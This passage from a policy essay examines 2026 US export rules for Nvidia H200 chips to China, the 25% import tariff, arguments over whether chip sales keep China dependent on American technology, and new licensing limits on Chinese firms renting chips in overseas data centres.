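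BIS released the rule for these sales on 13 January 2026. Under it, BIS reviews applications for the H200 and comparable AMD chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. A US laboratory must test the chips, and a company can send China no more than half as many as it sells at home, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). These conditions are closer than a fee to the measures Harrell had said might address a security threat. But they are hard to enforce. In BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*, a former Biden official warned that the rule relies on Chinese buyers to be truthful about their own customers.

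The day after the rule came out, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. According to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors*, the easier licence review covers only chips exported from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring its H200s in from Taiwan before sending them on to China. The importer owes the tariff when the chips enter the United States and gets no refund when they leave. Chips for listed domestic uses are exempt.

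The government therefore collects its 25% as an import duty, which the Constitution allows. HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips* judged this less likely to attract legal scrutiny than a cut of export sales. A challenger could still argue that a tariff that falls mainly on goods bound for other countries is in effect an export tax. Routing the chips through the US also weakens one of the replies Harrell had foreseen, because an H200 shipped to China from an American port is plainly an export from a US state.

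Harrell had told Lawfare he would watch whether the revenue share spread to other goods or faded away. Within five months it had risen from 15% to 25% and moved to a much better chip, the H200. The latest remarks found from him on chip sales to China date from November 2025, and they don't make clear what he thinks of the H200. That chip was less advanced than Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which remained off limits. But he had favoured restricting the H20, and the case for restricting the H200 is stronger.

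### Do sales keep China dependent?

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese companies should buy American chips when they can, and Chinese chipmakers should lose business. But Beijing told companies to stop buying the H20, citing security concerns, and so spared Huawei the competition. According to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, the White House hoped the H200 would be powerful enough for China to let it in.

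ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) makes a good case for trying. It found strong demand for the H200 among Chinese companies, and argued that developers used to one chip platform are reluctant to switch because of the costly delays. Like Harrell, ITIF opposed the government taking a cut of the revenue, though its reason was that chipmakers could otherwise spend the money on research.

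But Chinese companies can't buy chips that their government won't let in. In January 2026 the hardware site 3DTested relayed a report that Chinese customs officers had orders to block H200s. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, told Reuters that using the H200 to keep China dependent was "a delusion", because China would keep developing its own chip industry regardless. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that China tends to restrict foreign firms' access to its market as Chinese firms catch up. Beijing could therefore let American chips in while it needs them and shut them out later.

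Nvidia blames the controls for China's progress. A spokesman said in Semafor's *With chip exports, the US-China AI race will go global* that they had only fuelled America's foreign competitors. Rhodium Group partly agrees, saying in *Back to the Future* that Biden's controls greatly accelerated China's drive for self-reliance. But Rhodium doesn't think renewed sales can reverse this, because keeping China dependent on American technology is incompatible with Beijing's plans. Both claims may be true, since the controls could have sped up Chinese chipmaking even if lifting them wouldn't slow it down.

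Allen had argued after R1 that the controls left more chips for American customers, but CSIS's *Export Controls* reports that some analysts now fear making H200s for China will leave fewer. Winter-Levy had explained in August that Nvidia might want to sell to China even when it could sell every chip elsewhere, because demand might ease in a few years, and losing such a big market would then matter more.

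By late 2026 opinion in Washington was moving against the sales. Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the claim that selling chips would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, thought tighter controls had become more likely, but attributed this to scrutiny of Nvidia. A scandal surrounding Huang had drawn attention to the company in November, and officials were asking how well it had complied with the export rules. Doubts about the dependence argument were therefore only part of the reason opinion shifted.

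Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reported that Bessent still saw no need for further restrictions on older Nvidia chips after Congress released information on the sales to China that the Commerce Department had approved. A list of approvals can't settle the argument, because that would take figures on how many chips arrived and how many of them replaced purchases from Huawei.

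### Chips that China rents

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. As of January 2026, BIS did not count cloud computing as an export, according to Wise's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*. The House voted 369 to 22 that month to give BIS authority over remote access, one day before BIS eased the rules for the H200. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the two developments sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve.

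Egan had argued to Lawfare that renting was better for the United States than selling. A trusted American cloud company can limit how much computing power a Chinese customer uses and end access if relations worsen, but nobody can recall a chip already in China. Renting would also take business from Chinese chipmakers, which is the point of the dependence argument.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted chip rentals too. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule's effect will depend on how officials use it, because it gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, according to Wang (2026) in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI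 Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*.

Citing unnamed sources, The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. This is a company's forecast, and it assumes a complete cut-off, which the rule may not bring about. Still, it is direct evidence that less compute would mean slower releases, and slowing China down was the aim Harrell gave for the controls in 2024.

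The forecast also suggests that Moonshot still depends heavily on American chips, four years after the first controls. Huang treats this kind of dependence as an American advantage. But the United States can use it against China only by withholding the chips, which gives Chinese labs another reason to switch to Huawei.
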